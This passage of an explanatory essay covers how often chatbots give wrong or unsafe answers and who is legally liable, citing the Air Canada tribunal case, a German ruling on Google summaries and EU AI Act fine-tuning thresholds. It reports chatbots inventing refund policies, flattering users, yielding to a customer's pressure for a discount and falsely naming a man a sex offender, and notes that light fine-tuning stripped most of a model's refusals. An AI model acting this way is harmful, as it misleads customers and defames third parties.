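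Even a known error rate can mislead if it is multiplied by the wrong total. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites tests in which about 10 per cent of Google's AI search summaries contained mistakes. It multiplies this rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure is right only if every search produces a summary. If a fifth of them did, it would be about 3,200.

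Researchers can measure errors directly by asking the questions themselves. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a February 2026 study in which researchers wrote 222 medical questions in the style of real patients and put each one to four systems. Sixteen doctors then judged the 888 answers. They rated 5 per cent of Claude's answers unsafe and 13.5 per cent of GPT-4o's. They found some problem in 21.6 per cent of Claude's answers, the lowest share of the four, and in 43.2 per cent of Llama's, the highest.

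No hospital or company had adapted these general models, so patients can get unsafe advice even from models that haven't been fine-tuned for a task. The rates apply only to that set of questions, and all four models will have successors by now.

There is even less evidence on company chatbots. The closest is a test of three American city chatbots by Liu, Hu and colleagues, who deliberately chose hard questions. In mental health, an August 2026 review of 119 papers identified 22 kinds of harm from chatbots. According to SmarterArticles, the review concluded that nobody yet knows how often chatbots invent facts, show bias or flatter users in practice, or how much this affects people.

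A company could easily measure how often its chatbot invents policies, since it holds all the conversations. If Merrow's staff checked 1,000 random chats against the fare rules and found 10 invented policies, the true rate would probably lie between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. Errors this common, unlike rare harmful answers, show up in a random sample.

### Who answers for the harm

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

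The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. A seller commits this if it doesn't take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and a customer loses money by relying on it. Air Canada pointed out that another page of its site gave the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to believe. Rivers awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

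This tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough that they could apply it too. Hinojosa reaches the same result through the law of agency. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer permits, and apparent authority to do what the employer leads customers to think is permitted. A bot that carries the company's branding and appears where customers go for help looks authorised to explain a policy. Hinojosa argues that a standard disclaimer shouldn't change this, because customers can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. The 80 per cent discount is a harder case, because a customer who has to press a bot for an hour before it agrees has some reason to doubt that the shop would.

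In June 2026 a German court extended the idea to search. According to Schneier and Sanders, it held Google liable for its AI summaries, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities", and rejected the defence that users can check the facts for themselves. Schneier and Sanders write as though the ruling might not stand. In a related suit, still under way in Ontario that month, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing over a Google summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender. A false summary can therefore harm someone other than the person who asked the question.

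Critics of this approach fear that companies will delay useful products or spend too much on compliance. Hinojosa answers that the company chose to use the bot and is best placed to prevent the harm. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI lawyers and doctors may be unprofitable if their owners have to pay for every mistake, and say they are content with that.

None of these arguments depends on whether the company fine-tuned its model. If Merrow's bot promises a refund, the customer has the same claim either way. Fine-tuning could matter in judging whether the company took reasonable care, because a company that fine-tuned a model and never tested the result would presumably have more trouble showing that it did.

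Some American states have gone further than imposing liability after AI therapy causes harm. A Vermont law signed in June 2026 requires a licensed professional to review mental health advice from an AI before it reaches the patient. Dartmouth's staff provided similar oversight in the Therabot trial, but they read the messages as they went out. New Hampshire considered regulating such tools as unlicensed practice, but has so far only sent the question to a study committee.

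Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that modifies such a model, by fine-tuning it for example, can become a provider itself. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest counting the company as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Even then, the company's duties as a provider cover only its own changes.

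Merrow would come nowhere near that. A common estimate of the computation in training is six operations for each weight and each token. Suppose Merrow tunes Llama-3.1-8B on 500 conversations of 1,000 tokens, three times over, for a total of 1.5 million tokens. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion. With N as the number of weights, the ratio is

$$\frac{6 \times N \times 1{,}500{,}000}{6 \times N \times 15{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

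Merrow would still have other duties under the Act. Since August 2026, the Act has required that people dealing with a chatbot be able to tell it is a machine. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets credit, apply whether or not anyone has tuned the model.

The threshold is based on how much computation went into a change, not on what the change did. Guo and colleagues removed most of the same model's refusals with 100 examples from Alpaca, which took even less computation than Merrow's training would. A company could do that by accident, and the guidelines would still treat it as only a user of somebody else's model.
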